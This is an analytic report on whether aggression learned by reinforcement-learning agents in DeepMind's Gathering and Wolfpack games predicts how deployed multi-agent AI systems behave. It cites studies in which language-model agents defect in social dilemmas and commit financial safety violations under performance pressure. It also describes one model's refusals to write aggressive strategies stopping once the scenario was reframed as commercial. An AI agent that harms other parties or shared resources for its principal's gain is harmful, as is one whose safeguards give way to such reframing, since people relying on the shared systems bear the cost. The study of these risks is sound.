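# Whether aggression learned by AI agents in simulated social dilemmas carries over to deployed multi-agent systems

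## The grid-world games and what it would mean for their results to carry over

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act that way. Fishing fleets that share a stock face one, and so do drivers merging at a bottleneck. Social scientists and biologists have studied these situations for decades with small games on paper. More recently, computer scientists have built them as simple video games and let AI agents learn to play. In the best-known case, which DeepMind published in 2017, two agents gathered apples on a small grid and learned to knock each other out of play with a beam when apples were scarce.

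AI agents now also interact outside games, where they set prices, trade, drive and share software systems. Here, a deployed multi-agent system means several AI agents that run for different parties or tasks and whose actions affect one another with real consequences. Researchers disagree about whether the aggression in the games is evidence of how such systems will behave. Some treat the games as a forecast of deployed behaviour, some think they are little guide to it, and others take a position in between, that only the conditions for conflict carry over. Much of the disagreement is about what the agents in the games learned, and what they learned it from.

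### The payoffs that make a dilemma

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's blog post on the experiments (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), introduces the subject with the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If one testifies and the other keeps silent, the first goes free and the other serves three years. Each serves two years if both testify and one year if neither does. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does. So two suspects who reason correctly both testify, and each serves a year more than if both had kept silent.

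Game theorists reduce this to four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment when both defect, that is, when both serve themselves at the other's expense. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the research paper itself, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when the payoffs meet four conditions:

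1. R > P: both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.
2. R > S: cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. The first of these is greed: exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one. The second is fear: against a defector, it is better to defect too.

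In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. These payoffs meet the first three conditions, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4. They also meet both halves of the fourth, since 4 > 3 gives greed and 1 > 0 gives fear. Two other classic games meet the conditions with only one of the two motives.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
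| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but cooperating with a defector is still better than mutual defection, which leaves both with nothing. In Stag Hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, and a player defects only out of fear that the partner will.

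### From a single choice to learned behaviour

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues object that real dilemmas stretch over time, that people cooperate to varying degrees, and that each side acts on partial information, with some early signs of what the other is starting to do. Their main objection is that "cooperate" and "defect" are labels for whole courses of behaviour, which players have to learn to carry out. They therefore proposed the sequential social dilemma, which runs over many steps and in which both cooperating and defecting are skills.

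Their agents learned these skills by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a technical overview of the field, describes the basic loop. The agent chooses an action, receives an observation from the environment, updates its internal state and chooses again. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The programmer defines the reward but not the policy, and training aims to find a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible.

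Agents of this kind usually give later rewards less weight, and the discount factor sets how much less. At 0.99 per step, the default in DeepMind's games, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9, it would count for almost nothing.

When several learners share a world, the setting is a Markov game. Each player may see only part of the world's current state. All players act simultaneously, and the state and their actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest case, with a single state that both players can see in full.

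The rules of such a game don't specify the four payoffs of a social dilemma, so researchers have to estimate them from play. Leibo and colleagues start with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, and calculate what a member of each set earns on average against a member of each. These averages are R, S, T and P, and together they form the empirical payoff matrix. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the matrix meets the four conditions from at least some states. The researcher has to decide which policies belong in each set. Aggressiveness comes in degrees, so policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and any in between count as neither.

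### Gathering

In Gathering, players collect apples from a patch on a two-dimensional grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back a fixed number of steps after a player collects it. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and hitting the rival twice "tags" it, removing it from play for a time. Tagging doesn't add or subtract points for either player, so under the rules the only reason to tag is to get apples the rival would otherwise have taken.

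A player sees a window of 16 by 21 squares that reaches 15 squares ahead. It has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam, and standing still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a recent study that still uses Gathering, sets both the regrowth time and the removal time at 25 steps, so one successful attack removes a rival for a fortieth of the episode.

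Each player in the 2017 experiments was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run. The default networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units. After each experience the learning rule nudges an estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here Q(s,a) is the current estimate for action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new situation, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with the sum of the reward and the highest return the agent now expects from s′, discounted by γ.

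This rule explains how an agent can come to value firing a beam that gives no reward. With the rival gone, the agent collects more apples, so its value estimates for those situations rise. Later corrections pass part of that rise back to the shot that removed the rival, then to the first hit, then to the turn that brought the rival into line. None of this requires a wish to harm, or even a concept of another player. The agents learned independently, each treating the other as part of the environment without reasoning about what the other was learning. Joel Leibo, the paper's first author, said in a Bloomberg report from the same month, carried by TechCentral as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intent.

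Training ran for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes. The agents began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to a tenth. The researchers varied how long an apple took to grow back, which controlled how scarce apples were, and how long a tagged player stayed out, across training runs. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired the beam, relative to the time both players were on the grid.

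Agents that trained with slow regrowth or long removal fired a great deal, while those that trained with plentiful apples or short removal fired less. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted, and where further learning changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it. A longer removal gives the player who fires more time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", but it is the player who gets hit who bears it.

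The measure's obvious weakness is that it counts shots, not hits, so an agent that fires repeatedly into an empty corner scores as aggressive. The researchers treat beam use as a proxy for the tendency to defect, which seems reasonable here because firing takes up a step that the agent could have spent on apples. Still, "aggression" in this experiment means how often an agent fires, and the more dramatic descriptions of the result are based on that rate.

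The researchers then had to show that the situation was a social dilemma. They used policies trained with plentiful apples and short removal as the cooperative set, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removal as the defecting set. They drew policies from both sets, paired them for an episode, entered each player's reward in the corresponding cell of the table, and repeated this until the averages settled. They did this for each combination of regrowth and removal time.

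Some combinations produced no dilemma. Most of those that met the four conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas, where both greed and fear favor aggression. Greed was a motive because an aggressive agent that met a peaceful one removed it and took all the apples. There was also reason for fear, since a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got any apples, while two aggressive agents tended to take turns tagging each other, which gave both some time alone with the apples.

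This procedure already includes a small case of carryover. It labels policies by the conditions in which they trained and also plays them at other settings, so an agent that learned to tag when apples were scarce may use the same policy when they are plentiful. The matrix measures what happens when such an agent meets a peaceful one. However, the rules, the map and the eight actions stay the same throughout, so this is a much smaller change than moving the agent to a different environment.

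### Wolfpack

The second game has the opposite structure. Two players, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of the capture earns a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The rationale is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while a pair can defend it. Hunting together counts as cooperating and hunting alone as defecting.

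The researchers varied the capture radius and the bonus for a joint capture, and measured the average number of wolves present at each kill. A larger radius and a larger bonus both led to more joint hunting. The agents learned two ways of cooperating. Either the wolves found each other first and then hunted the prey together, or one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. When the researchers built payoff matrices as they had for Gathering, using policies trained with a high bonus and a large radius as the cooperators, they found examples of all three classic dilemmas: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

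A wolf that hunts alone in Wolfpack leaves its partner without a share but cannot disable or block it, because the rules include no such action between wolves. Aggression, meaning behaviour that disables, blocks or damages another agent, is therefore only one form of defection, and of the two games only Gathering includes it. Evidence that agents defect in other settings, for instance by free-riding, would not by itself show that they become aggressive there.

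### When the learners change

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the rules the same and varied the agents' discount factor, the amount of stored experience they learned from, and the size of their networks.

Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging takes time now and yields apples only later, so an agent that gives later apples little weight has little reason to tag. But when apples were very plentiful, even far-sighted agents did not learn to tag, because apples grew back faster than a single agent could pick them and a rival did not reduce its harvest. The finding runs against a common intuition about human dilemmas, in which patience tends to support cooperation because people expect retaliation or a shared future. These agents could not remember who had tagged them earlier in an episode,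 so they could not reason this way.

More stored experience had the opposite effect. Agents that stored a million steps defected less in both games than agents that stored 100,000. The researchers suggest that in Gathering, more experience of the other player improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, which makes tagging less rewarding, and that in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more chance to learn to hunt together.

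Agents with larger neural networks tagged more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack, so they were less cooperative in the first game and more cooperative in the second. The paper's explanation is that larger networks can learn harder skills, and that the harder skill is aggression in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack. An agent in Gathering can collect apples peacefully with little regard for its rival, but must track the rival's movements to hit it twice. In Wolfpack, hunting together requires coordination, whereas a lone hunter can ignore its partner.

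That account is plausible and fits both games, but it came after the result. The researchers compared only two network sizes and did not separately measure how hard each skill was to learn. The account also gives little support to the newspaper version of the finding. The Bloomberg report on TechCentral refers to "more intelligent agents" and describes their greater readiness to tag as chilling, though it also reports the opposite result for Wolfpack and the explanation for both. The paper does say that network size "may be interpreted as" cognitive capacity. Even so, the finding is that agents use added capacity to learn whatever behaviour is both difficult and rewarding under the rules. Anyone extending it to a more capable AI system in another setting would first have to know which behaviour is the difficult one there.

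Leibo and colleagues regard the difference between Gathering and Wolfpack as their main argument for the new kind of model. Gathering's payoff table would be a Prisoner's Dilemma and Wolfpack's could be one too, so a theorist working only from the tables would expect similar behaviour in both. The agents learned to behave differently because the games required different skills. In situations like Gathering, cooperation is the easy default and conflict has to be learned, while the reverse is true in situations like Wolfpack. A researcher modelling a real dilemma must therefore choose between the two kinds of game, and that choice can reverse the prediction. Anyone who uses the results on scarcity in Gathering to predict behaviour in a market or on a road must first argue that the setting is more like Gathering than like Wolfpack.

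### What the researchers claimed for the real world

The paper's claims are fairly modest. Leibo and colleagues predict from the Gathering game that conflict may emerge from competition over scarce resources and is less likely when resources are plentiful. They propose that researchers could use such games to simulate outside interventions, for example in the use of renewable resources, and that the effort of learning a strategy may matter for policy on real dilemmas. They call their approach descriptive, meaning that they study the social effects that follow when every agent uses a given learning rule. A different rule might have different effects.

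In DeepMind's blog post, Leibo and colleagues go further, writing that the work may help people to understand and control complex multi-agent systems such as the economy, traffic and environmental challenges. They liken the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, and conclude that such models make it possible to test policies on simulated systems of interacting agents, "both human and artificial".

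Those last words are the post's only direct reference to artificial agents as something the model might describe. The economy and traffic of 2017 consisted mostly of people, and the post presents the games chiefly as a model of human society. A Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral links the research more clearly to AI systems in use. It said the research had no immediate real-world application but might eventually help DeepMind design agents that could navigate among people and other machines in transport networks or stock markets. This is a hope about design rather than a prediction that deployed agents will fight. Later work in the same line has moved closer to deployment as a goal. Researchers kept returning to these games after *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), a follow-up on a shared resource, and *Cooperation Without Shared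 Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) justifies studying cooperation among learning agents partly by the aim of using them in realistic, complex settings.

The paper also sets a limit that the blog post leaves out. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation, because deep Q-networks belong to a class of learning methods that many scientists use to explain how animals form habits. These methods are model-free, meaning that the agent stores what its actions have been worth and has no model of the world with which to think ahead. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, a 2021 editorial, describes the corresponding account of human habit, in which people respond on the basis of past rewards, regardless of their present goals and what they know about causes and effects. Psychologists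 do not all agree with this account. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a 2024 report of experiments on how people form habits, objects that model-free learning always depends on the value of outcomes, while the mark of a habit is that it no longer does.

The 2017 model does not cover AI agents that can plan, remember a past attack, make a threat or strike a bargain. The Gathering agents also differ from *homo economicus*, the rational actor of economic theory, who works out what others will do and responds to it. They adjusted to each other without any such reasoning. Leibo told Bloomberg that it would be interesting to give agents the ability to reason about the beliefs and goals of others. The experiments cannot show whether that would lead to more tagging or less.

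### Four things that "carry over" could mean

People who ask whether the aggression carries over may mean different things, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another. This report distinguishes four senses below, a division that Leibo and his co-authors do not make.

The most literal form of carry-over would be to deploy the trained policy itself outside the game. Nobody proposes this for the Gathering agents. Their policies turn a picture of 16 by 21 coloured squares into one of eight moves, which is of no use to an exchange or a warehouse. The idea makes more sense for other simulations, such as those in which engineers train a driving policy before installing it in a car.

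A weaker and more interesting claim is that the pattern transfers, meaning that the same conditions, such as scarcity, raise aggression in both the game and the deployed system, though the agents differ. The blog post's remarks about the economy and traffic depend on a claim like this. Suppose that several firms' agents share a limited pool of computing time and can cancel one another's jobs. If the pattern transfers, cancellations should rise as computing time runs short, and rise further if a cancelled job must wait longer to rejoin the queue. The claim is about the direction of change, so the pattern could be present in a system whose agents hardly ever attack each other and absent from a very hostile one. The 2017 experiments establish the pattern in one game but included no deployed system, so evidence about deployed systems has to come from elsewhere.

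Transfer of the disposition means that a single model behaves in deployment as it learned to behave, or as researchers saw it behave, in the game. This requires a model that can both play the game and do the deployed task. A Q-network that plays Gathering can do nothing else, so the question does not arise for the original agents. It does arise for a language-model agent, meaning a large language model that has tools and a goal and acts over many steps, because the same model can play a game in text and then negotiate with a supplier. This sense of transfer covers two claims. Training on the game might instil a tendency that the model then shows elsewhere, or the game might only bring out a tendency that earlier training had already produced. A developer worried about the first would look at what goes into training. The second would make the game useful as a test.

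Predictive validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which test scores predict behaviour outside the test. To measure it, a researcher would score many models in the game, observe the same models in deployment, and check whether those that tagged most also caused the most trouble. Aggression could carry over even if the scores had no predictive validity. If all models tagged at nearly the same rate, each might be just as aggressive in deployment as in the game, and the scores would still be useless for choosing between them. Scores might also predict trouble for reasons largely unrelated to aggression. Larger networks tagged more in Gathering, apparently because they were better at a difficult skill. If more capable models also did more damage in deployment simply because they could do more of everything, the scores would predict the damage without measuring any hostile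 tendency. A company that only wanted to pick the safer of two models might be content with such a test, but it would be a poor guide to making either model less aggressive.

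## The case that the games predict how deployed agents will behave

The case for treating the games as a forecast rests on incentives. If an agent can gain at others' expense, and training or the market rewards it for its gains, it will tend to end up acting at others' expense, whatever kind of program it is. On this argument, the pattern can carry over to deployed agents even though the networks that learned to play Gathering have little in common with a commercial language model. The argument doesn't depend on the disposition of any one model.

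### From separate owners to conflict

Deployed agents work for different people. Much work on AI safety tries to make an agent do what its principal (the person or firm it acts for) wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that this is "insufficient to prevent conflict if those actors have diverging interests". Two assistants that serve their owners perfectly will still compete for the last seat on a flight if both owners want it, and more faithful assistants may compete harder.

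Deployed agents also draw on shared resources. One of the report's examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many assistants, each with its own user, that all rely on one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can send as many requests as would help its user, or hold back to keep the service available. If too many send freely, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants can't identify each other or negotiate, and they act too often for users to approve each decision.

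Deployed automated systems have already degraded shared resources. Willis and colleagues cite the crawlers that download training data for language models, which sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. The outages were accidental, and a crawler can overload a site without having learned anything from competition, so the outages aren't evidence that competition teaches automated systems to degrade shared resources.

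The next step in the argument is that some process rewards agents for individual success. Hammond and colleagues describe two such processes: training, and developers' and users' later choices about which models to keep, copy or drop. They think it plausible that evolution favoured aggression, vengefulness and selfishness in humans, and that competitive training could favour the same traits in AI systems. They worry most about selection by relative performance, where one agent's loss is another's gain. Results from Gathering suggest that aggression can develop without such selection, since agents in that game earned reward only for their own apples.

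Training is probably the weaker of the two processes at present. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle strategic interaction with competing or hostile agents. The argument therefore relies on selection after training. Such selection requires that agents differ, that copies inherit the differences, and that some agents leave more copies than others. Successful behaviour then spreads even if no person or agent intends it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies market selection to language-model agents that answer arithmetic problems. Researchers still dispute how far AI systems evolve in this way, and the paper presents its result as one data point.

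The games complete the argument by showing where such pressure can lead. The apples stand for any contested resource and the beam for any action that shuts a rival out, so the argument doesn't depend on these details. In GovSim, another simulation, language models fish a shared lake, graze a common pasture or manage pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Hammond and colleagues write that this fits earlier work on sequential social dilemmas, including the 2017 experiments. In these dilemmas, agents can react to each other over time and so build trust or retaliate.

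That explanation suits GovSim better than Gathering, whose agents had no memory of an earlier attack to retaliate for. The two experiments do share the incentive, which can be enough for a defender of the argument. A bigger difficulty is that overfishing is defection but not aggression. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome between parties with partly shared interests in which one party could be made better off without making another worse off. That covers both war and overfishing, so a forecast of conflict in this sense is much easier to confirm than a forecast that deployed agents will attack each other.

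### How firmly its supporters hold it

Joel Leibo, the first author of the 2017 paper, also co-wrote Hammond and colleagues' report and the study by Willis and colleagues, so part of the case comes from the person who ran the original experiments. But the report has more than 40 authors, and a note in it says that they do not necessarily agree with every claim. Hammond and colleagues also word their claims cautiously, writing that competitive training "could" select for aggression and that agents that share resources "may" repeat the tragedy of the commons. They call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments, which suggests they do not consider the match established.

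Willis and colleagues write that competitive pressures may drive deployed systems towards "aggressive equilibria", stable states in which each agent's aggression is its best response to the aggression of the others. They cite *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems. The survey makes the more general point that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, because they can still face social dilemmas such as arms races. But Anwar and colleagues also consider it unclear how far findings from multi-agent reinforcement learning apply to language models.

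The strong form of this view is drawn from the work of researchers who mostly hold a weaker one. The best evidence for the strong form is the experiment by Willis and colleagues, which includes language models, large groups, and users who choose between agents, all of which the 2017 games lacked.

### Hundreds of agents in three dilemmas

Each of the three games lasts 20 rounds, and in every round each player either cooperates or defects. Players learn how many others cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, and they can't communicate.

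In the public goods game, each player has 1 unit per round to contribute or keep. The game doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among everyone, including those who kept their unit. A contributor in a group of 4 therefore gets back 2/4 = 0.5 and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, and loses about 0.97. Members of the larger group therefore have much less reason to contribute, even though each contribution still produces a net gain of 1 for the group as a whole.

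In the collective risk game, if at least half the players contribute, everyone receives 2, and anyone who doesn't contribute also keeps 1. In the common pool game, players harvest from a stock such as a forest. If everyone shows restraint, the stock grows back in full, but one round in which everyone takes the larger harvest destroys it for good.

Willis and colleagues asked each language model to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into a short program, instead of having it play these games move by move. Every request called for a Collective or a Selfish attitude. Each attitude was expressed through four synonyms, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for Selfish. Three of the smaller commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) each wrote 512 strategies per attitude and game,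 for a total of 9,216 across the three models.

One of GPT's representative Selfish strategies for the public goods game defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it contributes only after at least half of the other players have contributed for two rounds in a row, and it stops for good if fewer than half contribute in two consecutive rounds. In a group made up entirely of such programs, no member ever contributes, because each contributes only after others have. Gemini's Selfish strategies more often began by cooperating, and Gemini's groups did well in this game even when every member had a Selfish prompt.

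The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its model and attitude. In each generation the assistants played in groups of 4 or, in a separate experiment, groups of 64. Every user then compared payoffs with one randomly chosen other user and might copy that user's choice of model and attitude. The probability of copying followed the Fermi rule, a standard formula in evolutionary game theory:

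$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

Here π_i is the user's own payoff and π_j is the other user's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the chance of copying. With β at 1, as in the main experiment, a user who sees a payoff 0.2 higher copies with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%, while the better-off user would copy the worse-off one with probability 45%. This small difference accumulates over generations. If there were only two kinds of assistant and the payoff gap stayed at 0.2, the kind with the higher payoff would go from a tenth of users to nine tenths in about 45 generations. Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 generations, with a small rate of random switching, and averaged the last 100 generations across 100 runs.

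They report welfare efficiency, on which 0% is the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% the highest.

| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Users choosing Collective, groups of 4 | Users choosing Collective, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

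In the public goods game, the payoff formula makes welfare efficiency equal to the share of choices that were contributions, so the 4% means that about one choice in 25 was a contribution. The simulated users' 23% in the collective risk game is no better, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores about 24%. That score is above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when a group falls one contributor short of the threshold and wastes everything its members gave.

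Group size matters partly because the return on a contribution shrinks as groups grow. Willis and colleagues add a second reason, which is that small groups sometimes consist by chance only of Collective assistants, whose high payoffs then attract imitators. If half of all users choose Collective, about one in 16 groups of four will consist only of such assistants, but a group of 64 almost never will.

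The effect of group size held up when the researchers varied β, the strength of imitation. With β at a quarter of its original value, welfare in groups of 64 was 19%, 26% and 24% for the three games in the order of the table. With β at four times its original value, it was 1%, 24% and 8%. In the common pool game with groups of 4, stronger imitation raised welfare to 94% even though the share of Collective users fell to 12%. Most users had moved to Gemini, which produces strategies that manage small commons well even when it is prompted to be selfish.

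Willis and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "indicative of risks and cross-model differences rather than as precise predictions" of what will happen in deployment. The strategies stay fixed once written, the games allow only two actions, and the simulated users care only about payoff, with no brand loyalty or switching costs. More seriously, none of the three games includes an action like tagging. The experiment therefore supports a forecast of defection in large anonymous groups, but supports a forecast of aggression only by analogy.

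### When selfishness does not pay

The argument from selection depends on aggression being successful. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) write in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, a forerunner of the larger study, that competitive pressure could lead to bad outcomes "if agents succeed through aggressive behaviours". In their experiment, aggressive strategies often didn't succeed.

ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 1,000 rounds. Each player scores 3 points in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points per round against its cooperative ones, while cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 against each other. Against aggressive opponents, the aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 and the cooperative ones 1.55.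 Aggression therefore scored higher only where it was already common. Both models' aggressive strategies also did poorly in a tournament against 11 standard programs written by people.

This is probably because a victim in a two-player game knows who defected and can defect in return, which is roughly what most of the cooperative strategies did. In an anonymous group of 64, a player who stops contributing punishes everybody, including those who contributed. Whether selection favours selfish agents in a real system may depend a good deal on whether the agents can recognise each other.

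Which model users adopt also depends on whom they imitate. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a collective risk game in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with a probability set by the researchers. Within a group, players who contribute less can expect to end up with more, unless the group misses the target and disaster is certain. So when a single group of six was the whole population, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. But when the researchers calculated the outcome for a population of 30 that mixed at random in groups of six, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk of disaster was moderate or high.

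Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six, while Willis and colleagues, whose 2026 result may seem to show the opposite, kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups. Both results are compatible with the idea that cooperation has a chance when small groups succeed or fail separately and users can see the difference.

### Selfish by instruction

An obvious objection to the 2026 experiment is that its selfish agents were following instructions. Their prompt required a strategy that clearly fits a "selfish" or "opportunistic" mindset. The Gathering result was interesting because the agents learned to tag without any such instruction.

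The reply is that users will write prompts asking for selfishness if they benefit from doing so, as the population of users learns to do in the simulation. This seems right, but it assumes that users can tell what benefits them. A trading firm measures its returns and would probably notice, but someone who picks an assistant for its price or tone may never find out that a more selfish one would have got them a faster connection.

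Developers might also train their models to refuse. In the 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often declined to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings. When Willis and colleagues moved the scenario to commercial engineering, the refusals stopped. Refusals that depend this much on the setting offer little protection in markets, where, according to the argument, the pressure would be greatest.

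There is some evidence that agents behave harmfully without being told to be selfish. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight language models in simulated economic settings and separated three sources of pressure: an explicit request from the user, pressure from other parties, and the agent's own pursuit of a performance target. All eight committed safety violations, in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases. Those rates combine the three sources, so they don't show how often models misbehave unasked. But violations also occurred without any unsafe request, and over 30 simulated periods some agents that had complied at first began committing violations as the pressure to perform grew. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models that debated under competitive pressure turned on each other in ways that made the debates less reliable. However, the researchers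 had made the pressure explicit and extreme, so this behaviour was still partly due to the prompt.

Other experiments suggest that current models tend to cooperate by default. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents played a game about sharing network resources and one about competing firms. They tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium, where each does best for itself given what the others do, at least when the prompts covered several rounds and made clear that both sides could gain. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed even when there was no risk of disaster and contributing could only cost them money. Most models contributed less when told that only their own cash mattered.

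A supporter of the argument can accept all of this and reply that selection would remove the cooperative default, since a user can override it with one sentence. Developers could remove it too, because reinforcement learning that rewards individual gain can make language models greedier even without a selfish instruction. A cooperative instruction doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. When Willis and colleagues filled groups of 64 entirely with Gemini's Collective strategies, the common pool yielded only about half of the welfare it could have.

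## The case that the games say little about deployed agents

Soon after DeepMind announced the Gathering result, Mike Loukides, a vice-president at the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (2017) that we learn "nothing at all" from it. The game lets players fire at opponents and rewards those who do it well, so an agent that fires is simply playing the game.

The strongest version of the sceptical case is that deployed agents will probably cause plenty of trouble, but that the game Gathering gives no reason to expect more or less of it. On this view, the agents' behaviour in the game came from its designers' choices about actions, learners and reward, and deployed agents differ on all three. Most critics defend only part of this case, and some had much older simulations in mind.

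### The designers supplied the beam

Loukides ends with the advice "Don't give your AIs guns," because agents can fire a beam only if they have one, and those that do will sometimes fire it.

The economist Ken Binmore raised a similar objection to the best-known simulation of cooperation, a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in 1984. In it, 63 computer programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, and Axelrod recommended it as a model for human cooperation. In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore objects that the result depended on which programs took part. In a later rerun of the evolutionary part of the study, Tit for Tat was the most common survivor but made up only a little over a sixth of the population. When the rerun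 started from the 26 simplest possible programs instead, more than half of the final population was usually Grim, which never forgives a defection. If the success of forgiving strategies depends on which programs are entered, whether Gathering agents look hostile may well depend on the eight actions available to them.

But the eight actions were the same in every run, while beam use rose and fell with the scarcity of apples. When apples were plentiful enough, the agents didn't learn to tag each other at all. The action set explains why conflict took the form of shooting, but not why scarcity produced more of it. This seems enough to refute the claim that we can learn nothing at all from the games. Sceptics can still argue that the amount of aggression means little, since a designer could probably have lowered it by letting agents fence off half the apples or trade them.

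*Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, a conference abstract, takes the objection further. Simulated agents "come equipped with the ability to cooperate or defect", so researchers can't use the models to learn which abilities cooperation requires. This objection applies only partly to Gathering, because its agents begin with random moves and have to learn to track and hit a rival.

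Loukides's remedy is also harder to apply outside a game. A designer can delete the beam because it does only one thing. The crawlers that brought down small code-hosting sites used ordinary page requests, which crawlers need in order to work at all.

### Small networks that did not reason about each other

Each Gathering network had roughly 34,000 adjustable weights, assuming every unit connects to all of its inputs, while a modest-sized language model has about 30 billion. The Gathering agents also did not reason about each other, and Leibo and colleagues claim to model only cooperation "by habit". A language-model agent can foresee retaliation, offer a deal or ask its owner what to do. It will also encounter partners it never met in training. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists cooperation with such partners among the field's challenges.

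The finding that larger networks tagged more in Gathering is weak evidence for the forecast, because it compared only two sizes and the effect went the other way in Wolfpack. Better evidence comes from agents that can reason about an opponent. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and prompted each model to maximise its own points. In single-round games, five of the six defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

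The ability to reason about others therefore doesn't produce cooperation on its own. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, such reasoning leads to defection. But the same models mostly cooperated once Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules, and they usually gave self-interest as their reason. A Q-network tags because tagging has been rewarded over thousands of episodes, whereas a language model can change its behavior when it reads a new rule. This difference is a good reason not to use the Q-network's rate of aggression to predict the language model's, but a weaker reason to doubt that incentives affect both.

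### Training, rules and human approval

The Gathering agents had no prior training and earned reward only for the apples they collected themselves. Developers of language-model agents start with a model that has learned from human writing. They then train it towards other objectives, add rules, restrict its tools and may require a person to approve important steps. A sceptic would say individual reward is therefore only one of several influences on how these agents behave, and perhaps a minor one.

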